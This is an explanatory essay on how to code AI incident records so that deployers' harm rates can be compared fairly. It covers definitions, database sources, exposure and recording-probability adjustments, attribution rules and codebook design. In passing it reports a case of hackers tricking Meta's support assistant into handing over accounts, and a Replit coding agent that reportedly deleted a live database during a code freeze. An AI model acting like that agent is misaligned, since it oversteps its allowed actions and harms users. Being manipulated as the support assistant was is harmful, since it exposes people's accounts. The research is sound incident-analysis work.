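# Coding AI incidents so that the risk of different deployers can be compared

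## What a comparison of deployers needs from incident records

AI incident databases are public collections of reports of harm involving artificial intelligence. Their entries include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent and injured workers, and a chatbot that told a student to die. The main databases grew out of private projects and spreadsheets of the late 2010s and now hold thousands of records between them. Their founders mostly wanted developers to learn from past failures, as aviation does from accident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists another use, estimating risks for insurance policies. A hospital choosing between two suppliers, or a regulator deciding whom to inspect first, might also turn to the records. Insurers, hospitals and regulators would all want to know whether one organisation deploys AI more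 safely than another.

The number of records under an organisation's name rises when its systems do more harm, but also when more people use them or journalists pay closer attention, so the count alone cannot show which deployer is riskier. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that recorded incidents grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already produced more than all of 2024. Use of AI also grew quickly over those years, so the average use may have become more dangerous, less dangerous, or neither. Differences in counts between two companies are ambiguous for the same reason.

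### Incident, hazard, provider, deployer

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led, or allegedly led, to harm. A *hazard* is an event or condition that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its own work or service. A clinic that buys a scheduling tool is only a deployer. Snap is both, because it makes the My AI chatbot and runs it inside Snapchat.

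The main public sources agree on the core of these definitions but differ on borderline cases, above all near misses. Suppose a scammer clones a relative's voice, and a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to transfer money. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives this as an example of near harm, which is enough for an incident in that database (AIID). For the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an incident requires actual harm. The foiled scam would be a hazard, which the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines as something that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". AIAAIC, a repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, has a broader definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,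 2026). It covers a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm", which would probably include the scam once someone publicised it. The European Union's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which excludes the foiled scam because it is limited to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

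AIID's definition of near harm also requires that something outside the system averted the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, that is near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not. The record therefore tends to leave out events that a deployer's built-in safeguards stopped and keep those that a bystander stopped. That seems right for comparing deployers' safety, though it depends on sources describing in enough detail how the harm was averted.

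A database's treatment of allegations can differ from its written definition of an incident. AIID openly includes allegations. Its definition begins with the word "alleged", and its editors do not try to adjudicate every factual claim. The OECD's definition does not contain that word and requires that AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, a phrase the AI Act also uses. Yet on 1 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as an incident a lawsuit in which parents from eight US states claim that Google's Gemini tools harm their children's education. The machine-written explanation beside the entry relies on the lawsuit's claim of harm.

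Allegations should stay in the data, because courts and investigators reach only some cases, and slowly. Each record should have a field for *evidence status*, showing whether the fact is alleged, admitted, or established by a court or investigation. Another field should separate hazards from incidents that caused harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records about AI agents, systems that act through tools and delegated authority. Of these, 285 came from security researchers who reported a flaw or demonstrated an attack, and only 5 of the 285 involved real harm. The other 202 came from attacks seen in actual use and from failures with no attacker, and 179 of them involved real harm. A company that invites researchers to probe its products will collect more records that involve no harm. Anyone who counts all records equally will then rate it as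 riskier than a company that turns researchers away.

Sources also define "deployer" differently. Atherton and McGregor include anyone who "intentionally used" the system, even attackers. When Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged the public databases for *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), they found that AIID named both Meta and the hackers as deployers in a case where hackers tricked Meta's support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts. The team instead recoded every case under the AI Act's definitions, which exclude people who use a system privately. Under those definitions, the threatening message to the student has a provider, Google, but no deployer. A rating of deployers has to either leave such cases out or count them against the provider, and it should apply the same choice to everyone.

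### Where the public records come from

The AI Incident Database is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation in the United States. Anyone can submit a news story or other document, which editors check and attach to a new or existing numbered incident. The numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, but there are slightly fewer incidents than that because editors retire a number when they find that two entries describe the same event. *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (AI Incident Database, 2026), a presentation from May, puts the number of submitted documents at 6,173, roughly four per incident number at the time. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incident numbers between May and July.

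AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later became an independent, open repository. It too takes submissions from the public and reviews them before entry. In September 2024 it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks especially for cases of demonstrable harm, but also for controversies in which secrecy about a system provoked a backlash, so a company can appear in the repository for being opaque without having injured anybody.

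The OECD's monitor is much larger and almost entirely automated. Software groups news articles about the same event, and a language model labels each group and writes the explanation. In early December 2026 the monitor showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. That total needs careful interpretation because some entries record only warnings about AI. One entry for 2 December covers interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could drive humanity extinct, and the monitor classifies it as a hazard with death as the type of harm. Other entries record warnings from central banks and ministers.

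The fourth source, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to sort AIID's reports by risk, cause and severity. It adds no new events, so combining its entries with AIID's would count the same harms twice. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents and that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation of the labels.

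The merged set that Allmendinger and colleagues built is the best guide to what remains after cleaning. They screened the OECD entries for whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it, then combined duplicates across AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 2,872 are in AIID or AIAAIC and 6,129 are only in the OECD monitor.

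Nearly all of this material reached the databases because an outsider made it public. Among 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' US securities filings, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. The records therefore depend heavily on what journalists, litigants and researchers notice, and they are a weak basis for comparing deployers unless those observers are about equally likely to notice a failure at any organisation.

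### Two older crafts

Medical malpractice insurers have worked with similar material for decades. When a patient's claim against a doctor ends in payment, dismissal or verdict, the insurer is left with a *closed claim*, a file that may hold the medical records, lawyers' letters, expert opinions and the sum paid. Trained reviewers, often nurses or doctors, code the file into fixed fields such as the injury, its severity and what went wrong. In the best-known research version, the American Society of Anesthesiologists' Closed Claims Project, practising anaesthesiologists have done this with standard forms since the mid-1980s. Like coders of AI incidents, these reviewers start from someone's complaint, reconstruct an event they did not see and have to divide responsibility among several parties. Both groups also work from skewed samples, since most injured patients never sue. But a closed claim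 records a finished dispute, with material from two opposing sides that had money at stake, while a news story about a chatbot may end on the day the family complained. The insurer also knows how many doctors it covers and for how long, so it can calculate claims per doctor per year. AI incident databases have no comparable figures, and even the Closed Claims Project, which pools files from many insurers, has no count of the anaesthetics from which its claims arose.

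Legal scholars and political scientists code court decisions in a similar way. They choose a set of judicial opinions by a stated rule, read every one, and record the same items for each, such as who won, on what ground, and which facts the judge relied on. With a *codebook*, the written rules for doing this, a second reader can repeat the work and check whether the answers match. The Supreme Court Database, which the political scientist Harold Spaeth founded, contains decades of US rulings coded this way. An AI incident coder does much the same with news reports, and both kinds of coder are tempted to fill gaps from general knowledge. Court opinions are also a selected sample, because most disputes settle and never produce one. But these scholars study the opinion itself, which states the facts that the court accepted, whereas a news report about an AI failure is only evidence of an event.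 That evidence is often thin, and a second report may contradict it, so two coders can agree perfectly on what an article says and both be wrong about the event.

### From counts to harm rates

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely organisations use the systems, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. Written as an equation for one deployer over one period, this becomes:

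> expected recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or decisions made. The *harm rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and it is the quantity a buyer or insurer is after. The *recording probability* is the chance that an incident that happened appears in the database. Take two invented deployers that use AI for the same task and do harm equally often:

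| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 2 million |
| Harms per million uses | 4 | 4 |
| Harms that happened | 40 | 8 |
| Recording probability | 10% | 75% |
| Expected records | 4 | 6 |
| Expected records per million uses | 0.4 | 3 |

B is not worse than A, although it has 50% more records. The difference in how fully their incidents are recorded could have an innocent explanation. B might be a city agency that local reporters follow closely, and A might be a lender whose rejected applicants never learn that software turned them down.

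Dividing by exposure makes the error larger here. In the bottom row, B looks 7.5 times as dangerous as A, compared with 1.5 times in the raw counts. Exposure figures help only if the recording probabilities are similar or if someone has estimated them. Dividing each deployer's recorded rate by its estimated recording probability gives 4 harms per million for both A (0.4 divided by 10%) and B (3 divided by 75%).

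To rank A against B, an analyst needs only the ratio between their recording probabilities, not the exact value of either. Had both been 10%, or both 75%, A and B would have had the same number of records per million uses. Mengesha and colleagues use similar reasoning when they compare one period with the next, since a reporting bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out of the trend. There is much less reason to expect it to cancel out between two organisations. In the agent registry, a single website supplied 75 of the 336 records that Kumar and colleagues analyse most closely. Vendors whose products interest that site will have a higher recording probability than their rivals, whatever their harm rates. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their catalogue cannot support estimates of failure rates, because it has no usage figures and comes from a selected set of disclosures.

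Coding errors can also distort the comparison. If a coder assigns one of B's six records to A, the tally becomes five each and the apparent difference disappears for a reason unrelated to either organisation's conduct. The equation gives an expected number, but actual counts also vary around it by chance. If incidents enter the database independently, A will show at least as many records as B in about a third of such periods.

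Judging which deployers are more careful requires checking their *case mix* as well as calculating their harm rates correctly. Case mix is the combination of task, sector and affected people, which makes some deployments riskier whoever runs them. A and B do the same task by construction, but real deployers differ in case mix. A hospital that uses AI to triage emergency patients may cause more harm per million decisions than a shop that uses it to recommend shoes, even if the hospital is more careful.

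## Deciding what counts as one incident and who deployed the system

What a database's builder counts as one incident can change which deployer has the higher harm rate. For example, two hypothetical banks make the same number of credit decisions. At the first, a faulty model wrongly turns down 500 applicants over a year. At the second, the model makes 20 unrelated errors, each of which denies one customer a loan. If every victim is an incident, the first bank has 500 and the second has 20. If a continuing episode is one incident, the first bank has 1 and the second still has 20. If the unit is the faulty system, each bank has 1 and their rates are equal.

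### Events, episodes, victims and systems

AIID's editors have already met most of the hard cases. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed the more than 750 incidents then in the database and described those that were hard to handle with its methods. One is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm began to affect decisions, and the harm has no obvious end, since families fell into debt and many children went into foster care. AIID counts the whole scandal as one incident, but the editors admit there is also a case for counting the harm to each family separately.

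Disinformation campaigns raise a similar problem. A deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, got enough press coverage of its own to become an entry. Other entries cover entire Russian campaigns because journalists had reported many separate fakes in one story. How much a single "incident" in the database includes therefore depends partly on how reporters wrote about it.

Repeated failures also complicate the count. AIID has separate entries for individual crashes involving the same car models, and another for a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Anyone who adds these up may count some crashes twice. AIID's team proposed the *variant*, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as one already in the database. Editors then don't have to create a new incident for every bad translation by the same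 tool. But a rating that counts only incidents would miss these repeats, because a deployer that lets the same failure happen a hundred times will have one incident and 99 variants. The rating's builder has to count the variants too, or at least record how many there were.

Some entries describe no countable event. AIID includes a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. It is hard to identify any particular viewer as a victim, and Paeth and colleagues consider harms to society as a whole perhaps the hardest to compare with other harms. I would leave such entries out of a harm rate.

 

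The most workable unit for comparing deployers is one harmful event or one continuous episode at one deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues use nearly the same rule. They separate "the same harm by different actors", so the same fault at two hospitals counts as two incidents. The number of people harmed then needs its own field, or the bank with 500 refused applicants will look 20 times safer than its rival. The builder also has to define when an episode ends. One option is to end it when the deployer repairs or withdraws the system, so that a relapse after a repair counts as a new incident. But a deployer that never repairs anything would then have only one incident, so it also helps to record how long each episode lasted.

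### Attaching lawsuits and merging records

A single injury can lead to later news reports of a lawsuit, an investigation, a fine and a recall. Allmendinger and colleagues count all of these as part of the original incident. Without that rule, deployers in countries where people sue readily would have more recorded incidents per injury than deployers elsewhere.

Late news also distorts dates. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and its listing date in a database, the listing came a median of 117 days later, and at least 485 days later in a quarter of cases. A rating for 2025 that relies on listing dates will therefore partly describe harm from 2024 or earlier. To avoid this, their coders looked for the date the harm began and did not accept the date of a first lawsuit or news report instead. They found a start date for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents,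 so a builder will often have to use the listing date and should mark where it does so.

The same event can also appear in several databases. To merge AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, the team first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. Software then grouped records that were dated within 45 days of each other and used similar distinctive words in their titles and summaries, and a language model divided each group into incidents. In this step the model could not merge two AIID records or two AIAAIC records, because human editors had already judged them to be separate. The model compared those pairs using a different prompt. Whenever it found a match, it judged the pair twice more without seeing the first verdict, and the team used the majority verdict.

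The model is instructed to keep records separate when it is unsure, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. This rule suits a general database, where someone can find the duplicate later, but in a comparison of deployers each mistake favours a different kind of organisation. Missed merges inflate the counts of companies that attract a lot of coverage and litigation, because each extra article may be counted as a separate incident. For example, a lawsuit filed two years after an injury falls outside the 45-day window and may be recorded as a second incident. Wrong merges lower the counts of deployers that fail repeatedly in the same way, because software that compares words and dates has difficulty distinguishing two crashes of the same car model in the same month.

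No similarity threshold eliminates both wrong merges and missed duplicates, but whoever builds the database can make these errors correctable. The original records should stay in the database, linked to the merged incident, with a note of who or what merged them and why. For each organisation in the rating, a person can then check the merged records and the most similar pairs that the software left separate, which is far less work than checking the whole database.

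### How much evidence an entry needs

Researchers who code court decisions have to decide early on whether an allegation is enough to code a factor as present. Hall (2023), in *Coding Case Law for Public Health Law Evaluation*, advises them to consider this for each factor and, if an allegation is not enough, to decide what is. He adds that the procedural stage complicates the decision. When a US judge rules on a motion to dismiss, the opinion usually presents the plaintiff's account as true, because the judge has to assume it is at that stage. After a trial, the same sentence could be a finding of fact, so coders need a field for the procedural stage to tell the two apart.

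Malpractice researchers commonly define a claim as a written demand for compensation. A coder can check whether such a demand exists without deciding whether the doctor made a mistake, and records that judgment in a separate field. AI incident databases cannot adopt this definition, because many of their entries rest on news stories in which nobody demanded anything. But they can still set a low bar for including an incident and record its evidence status separately. Allmendinger and colleagues set a low bar by counting any harm that someone alleges in a lawsuit, complaint or investigation, but not harms that people merely fear. Their coders also had to support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the record or a linked article, which makes it easier to add an evidence status later.

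Each record needs more than one evidence status, as the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Prososki v. Regan* shows. In this divorce appeal, the husband's lawyer filed a brief that cited nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to real ones. The wife's side blamed generative AI. The lawyer denied using it and gave other explanations, including careless copying from a legal database, a cracked laptop screen and a mix-up of drafts. On 20 March 2026 the court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. It did not find the mix-up explanation credible, but it did not decide whether AI had been involved, because its analysis would be the same either way.

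On that date, the false citations were an established fact, but the use of AI was an allegation that the lawyer denied. Some secondary sources blurred this difference. Nebraska Public Media's headline, *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026), presents AI authorship as a fact, although the article itself is more careful. Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks rules on lawyers' use of AI, calls the case an "AI enforcement action". A coder who relied on either description could easily record the case as a confirmed AI error.

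An incident's status can also change. In April, News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (2026) still reported the lawyer's denial, along with 57 errors in 63 citations. Divorce.law, citing a local television station, reports that the lawyer later admitted in an affidavit to drafting the brief with AI. This account is second-hand, so a coder should look for the affidavit or the suspension order before changing the entry from "alleged" to "admitted".

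Each record therefore needs an evidence status for at least three claims: that the harm occurred, that an AI system contributed to it, and that the named organisation deployed the system. Each status should carry a date and a source, and a tick-box can show whether the organisation denies the allegation. One classification scheme on AIID's platform already works similarly. Its annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keep the supporting text and their reasons, so that later editors can upgrade or downgrade the label. Many claims will remain allegations. Paeth and colleagues point out that the logs may be gone, and that nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

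It is fairer to include allegations for every deployer than to rate deployers only on admitted or established facts. Companies often settle lawsuits without admitting anything, so counting only those facts would favour companies that can afford to settle early. Giving admitted incidents more weight than denied ones has a similar flaw, because it rewards denial. Once allegations are included, coders can check whether the ranking changes under a stricter standard.

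### Finding the deployer

Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about the risks that later caused harm, so they had to identify the organisations behind each incident. In their dataset, the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus (DISC), they compared the 9,001 merged incidents with 18,229 filings that 328 companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident, and a smaller language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a fixed 10% sample. Both used the records and linked articles and applied the AI Act's definitions. The models also recorded any *upstream provider*, the supplier of the component through which the harm occurred, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's product.

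The two models agreed much better about providers than about deployers. Over three runs, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86–0.92 for providers and 0.66–0.84 for deployers. It was 0.88–0.90 for the type of risk, 0.76–0.83 for who suffered the harm, and 0.73–0.80 for where the harm arose. A comparison with a human coder on 100 incidents gave a kappa of 0.92, but that figure covers all the labels together. Hall warns against relying on combined figures because they can hide serious problems in an important field.

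The field most important to a deployer rating is among the less reliable. This is unsurprising, because news stories tend to name the product, which usually identifies the provider, but may describe the organisation using it only as "a US regional bank", or not mention it at all. The DISC codebook has a separate status for each of these situations and another for personal use. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, the coders found no named provider or deployer. If someone building a rating drops incidents with an unnamed deployer, organisations that journalists tend not to name will look safer than they are.

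Even when the article names everyone, the coder has to make fine distinctions. Under the DISC rules, the exemption for private use does not cover someone who uses a chatbot to run a scam for money. The rules also count a platform as a deployer of its own AI when the AI answers in public. This second rule probably explains why Snap counts as a deployer when My AI posted a strange image to Snapchat's public Stories feature, while Google does not in the case of Gemini's private message to the student. However, the heading of the Snap example in the paper describes the company only as the provider, while the table below it lists Snap as both provider and deployer.

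Researchers who test a system already on the market also count as deployers. For example, Stanford researchers are listed as the deployer in a case where they found that five companies' speech recognition systems made more errors for Black speakers. In a rating of hospitals, this rule would penalise a teaching hospital for publishing tests of its own tools, so whoever builds the rating should label such tests and leave them out of the count.

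Because of these problems, a person should check the deployer field in every record that could belong to a rated organisation, including records that describe the deployer without naming it, and should accept "unknown" when the sources do not identify it. The coder also needs to link brands and subsidiaries to whoever owned them on the date of the incident, as the DISC team did. Otherwise, when a company buys a business, the business's earlier incidents will be counted against the buyer.

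Company filings supply little of the missing information. In half of the 1,901 incidents that the team matched to filings, the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after the harm. The filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation and concentration of power. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, and in 24% where they only deployed it. These figures use a loose standard, under which a general sentence such as "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count as disclosure.

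### One incident under three attribution rules

Suppose a software vendor builds a tool that summarises patient records, using another company's language model. A hospital buys the tool. One summary leaves out a drug allergy, a doctor relies on it, and the patient has a severe reaction. The hospital is the deployer, the vendor is the provider, and the model company is the upstream provider. Their counts depend on the attribution rule:

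| | Deployer only | Equal shares | Full count for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Software vendor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Model company | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When Allmendinger and colleagues report results by company, they use a version of the first rule. They assign each incident to its deployer, divide it equally if there are several, and assign it to the providers only if they can't identify a deployer. They leave out upstream providers. Adding them back as a check brought in 53 more incidents and barely changed the overall findings about disclosure. Including upstream providers could matter more for individual suppliers, since Alphabet gained 11 of those incidents and Meta 10.

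Equal shares keep the total correct, but they distort comparisons between hospitals. If a second hospital builds the same tool itself on the same model, it shares the incident only with the model company and is assigned half of it instead of a third. It then looks 50% worse, although its patients suffered the same harm. An insurer might still divide incidents to estimate who will pay, but it would need to base the shares on contracts and liability law, and there is no reason to expect those shares to be equal.

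In a deployer rating, the incident should count in full against the hospital, whoever built the tool. If several organisations deployed the system together, the incident should count in full against each of them but only once in the database-wide total. Coders should record the vendor and the model company in separate fields, so that providers can also be rated. If the same fault harms one patient at each of 30 hospitals, each hospital has one incident and the vendor has 30. That count is fair to the vendor only if its exposure includes use at all its customers, including hospitals where nothing went wrong.

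## Choosing the fields and writing the codebook

In the hospital example, one coder could record the missing drug allergy as a software failure, another as a medication error, and a third as a lapse in the doctor's checking, and all three would be right. The codebook therefore has to specify which facts coders record. For a deployer rating, it should include a field only if someone will use it to count harm, match incidents with exposure, estimate the recording probability, adjust for case mix or check the other fields.

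### What the existing schemes record

Builders can borrow from existing schemes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has a taxonomy of harms. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers technical causes, and two MIT taxonomies cover types of risk. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework has 29 criteria for the content of an incident report, and the Agent Incident Registry has fields for how AI agents fail.

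| Scheme | Question it answers | AIID incidents coded |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, second edition | Who suffered what harm? | 214 by September 2024 |
| GMF | What went wrong technically? | 188 by September 2024 |
| MIT causal and domain taxonomies | What kind of risk was it? | 988 on AIID's site, all in MIT's tracker |
| OECD criteria | What should a report contain? | Not applied in AIID |
| Agent Incident Registry | How did the agent come to cause harm? | Separate catalogue of 487 records |

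The first two counts come from Paeth and colleagues, who wrote when the AI Incident Database (AIID) held just over 750 incidents, so each of those two schemes covered roughly a quarter of the database. The figure of 988 is from AIID's *MIT* page. AIID's *List of taxonomies* names only the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes as applied.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains the CSET scheme, which counts something as AI harm only if a person, place or thing suffered harm, or could have, as a direct result of an AI system's behaviour. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi does not qualify, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. This definition excludes many entries in the AI Incident Database. In the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of the 16 coded incidents in law enforcement meet it, but only 7 of the 15 in health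 and social work do.

The CSET scheme divides harm into *tangible* harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, such as injury or lost money, and *intangible* harm, such as discrimination. The Dutch benefits scandal involved both, because families fell into debt and the system disproportionately accused immigrants of fraud. The scheme separates harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. When a self-driving car runs a red light, the result is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear, and only an "issue" if the junction is empty.

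For intangible harm, CSET's annotators dropped the distinction between actual and potential harm because the reports in AIID often lacked enough detail. This is a serious gap for anyone comparing lenders, whose typical harm is discrimination. A codebook for lenders needs its own rule for separating actual from potential discrimination. For example, coders could record discrimination as having occurred if a source identifies a person whom the system treated worse or reports a measured disparity in real decisions.

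In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor illustrate GMF with an incident in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The annotator first records the system's goal, translation, which the news reports state outright. The annotator then finds earlier incidents with translation software, such as gender bias in Google Translate, and uses them and expert knowledge to suggest the method, a neural network, and likely causes, including limited training data. In GMF's labels, "known" means almost certain and "potential" means probable.

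Outsiders usually know what a system was for but often have to guess how it worked. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists convolutional neural networks as a known technology in 47 incidents and a potential one in 39, but it lists no potential goal for more than one incident. Annotators consult the labels on earlier incidents, so a wrong guess can spread to later ones. A deployer rating can use the goal field, which helps to match incidents with exposure, and leave out the technology fields. GMF is also of little use when the software worked as intended and a person misused it, as with many deepfakes. This limitation is growing because systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository.

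MIT's domain taxonomy divides risks into seven kinds and 23 subtypes, such as fraud or unequal performance across groups. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or the AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The timing field is almost useless for comparing deployers, because 958 of the 988 incidents fall after deployment. The intent field is more helpful, because 416 incidents are coded as intentional and many of those are probably scams or fakes with no organisation to rate.

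The OECD's criteria cover what a person filing a report should state. The public databases leave much of this out. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the basic fields of AIID and AIAAIC and found that neither recorded an incident's severity, its cause or the version of the system. AIAAIC recorded the sector and the system's purpose, which AIID lacked, while AIID named the harmed parties. Agarwal and Nene propose 30 standard fields, but none for evidence status or the number of people harmed. Their definition of severity, "the level of impact or seriousness of the incident", would not help two coders settle a disagreement.

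For incidents involving agents, Kumar and colleagues record whether the agent acted, someone attacked it, or a person acted on its output. They code autonomy by what the agent did during the incident, not by how the vendor advertises it. For example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze. They code the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several commands without approval but was working on a task a user had given it.

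Their catalogue also shows which fields public sources cannot fill. How safeguards performed is unknown in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's level of access to tools is unknown in all 487. Kumar and colleagues enter "unknown" in such cases and do not treat a lack of information as evidence that a safeguard was missing. A rating of deployers' safeguards based on these records would mostly measure how much journalists and researchers had written about each deployer.

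### What malpractice coders add

Malpractice coders have much better files than AI incident coders do. CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's affiliated medical institutions, maintains a database with about 31% of US malpractice claims. Trained nurses code each claim from the medical and legal files, using a taxonomy written for malpractice, and meet regularly to discuss cases so that they apply it consistently.

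Schaffer, Yu-Moe and colleagues (2021), in *Rates and Characteristics of Medical Malpractice Claims Against Hospitalists*, used this database to study 1,216 claims about hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital inpatients. For each claim, the nurses had identified the clinical service primarily responsible for the patient. The data also included the other services named in the claim, and nursing appeared in 22% of claims. An AI codebook can likewise separate the organisation accountable for an incident from the others involved.

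*Contributing factors* are the circumstances that helped to produce the harm. According to *Using medicolegal data to support safe medical care* (2019), traditional analysis of legal cases focused on the physician and did not fully acknowledge the effects of the team, the organisation and the wider system. The new Canadian coding framework starts from the patient's experience and gives those other factors more weight.

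People coding AI incidents could easily make the same mistake with the model in the physician's place. Suppose a hospital's warning tool works correctly, but nobody has taught the night staff what its alerts mean. GMF has no suitable label for this because the causes it lists are technical, but a patient or insurer comparing hospitals would want to know about the missing training. A deployer codebook therefore needs fields for contributing factors in the staff and organisation as well as in the system. Coders relying on public sources will often have to enter "unknown" in the staff and organisation fields, so these should stay out of the rating's formula until coders can fill them for most deployers.

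### Severity scales

CRICO uses a severity scale from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of US state regulators. It runs from emotional injury through temporary and permanent injuries to death. Schaffer and colleagues grouped its levels into low, medium and high severity. In their data, 73% of claims were high severity and 55% involved a death. They could report deaths separately only because the nurses had coded the finer levels. The scale suits physical injuries to patients but works badly for chatbots. It puts all emotional injury in the low group, below a temporary minor physical injury, so a user's mental breakdown would be coded as less severe than a sprained wrist.

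CSET's first edition, which covered 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, rated every kind of harm on a single scale. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, "moderate" harm includes both injuries to people and material effects on financial, property or political interests, so the scale treats these as equally bad without explaining why. It also rates near misses as if the harm had happened, so a car that almost kills someone gets the same "severe" rating as one that does.

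The page's counts show that the annotators did not apply the severity scale consistently. They marked eight incidents as fatal, and a death should put an incident in one of the top two levels, "severe" or "critical". But only six incidents are "severe", and 93 of the 100 have one of the four lower or unclear values, so at most one can be "critical". At least one fatal incident therefore has the wrong severity or none. A simple automatic check that compares the two fields would catch this.

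The MIT tracker instead has a separate scale for each type of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original ten types. Five are mostly material: injury to people, lost money, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, breaches of privacy, violations of people's rights, and harm to democratic norms. Each scale has five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

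Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing for every type of harm. A 4 is the second-worst level for both financial loss and privacy, but the scale doesn't define how large a financial loss is as bad as a leak of a given size. The financial scale is enough to compare two lenders that both cause financial losses. Comparing a lender with a social network requires weighing money against privacy, and whoever computes the rating should state the weights they chose. Adding up the raw levels implicitly treats the same level as equally bad for every type of harm.

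In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the lowest severity level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being scored. A deployer with 20 trivial privacy breaches would therefore have the same privacy scores as one with 20 car crashes and no privacy breaches. Coders should first record whether a source reports each type of harm, and enter a severity only if it does.

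It also helps to define severity levels by things coders can count. In Mylius's spot checks, a language model's severity ratings differed from a human's more often in categories that depend on wording than in those based on quantities. The codebook can define levels of financial loss by sums of money. For discrimination, it might distinguish a temporary inconvenience from the loss of a job, home or freedom, with examples for each.

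### From draft to final codebook

Hall describes four steps for coding court decisions, which work just as well for AI incidents:

1. Draft the categories from the questions the study has to answer, and revise them with colleagues and experts.
2. Write the coding form and instructions, train the coders, and have several of them code the same sample independently.
3. Add, remove or rewrite categories where the pilot exposed problems, then train and test again as needed.
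4. Apply the finished codebook to everything, with a final formal test during or after this work.

Hoffmann and Frase add a useful first step, studying the records before choosing the fields. That would show, for instance, that AIID reports seldom contain technical details. The pilot sample should include difficult records, such as short news items and lawsuits with several defendants, as well as clear ones. Statistics on coders' agreement matter too, but even a simple list of their disagreements will show which instructions need work.

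Values within a field should be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, so that every case fits exactly one of them. An incident can cause several types of harm, so each type should have its own field with the values "reported" and "not reported". If a single field recorded only the main harm, coders would have to leave out either the debt or the discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

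Hall also recommends coding in finer detail than the analysis will need, because an analyst can merge categories later but cannot split them without rereading the sources. The US Court of Appeals Database has nine possible outcomes for a case, which researchers can reduce to wins and losses. For AI incidents, coders could record "hospital triage" and "reading X-rays" separately, even if the first rating combines them as health care.

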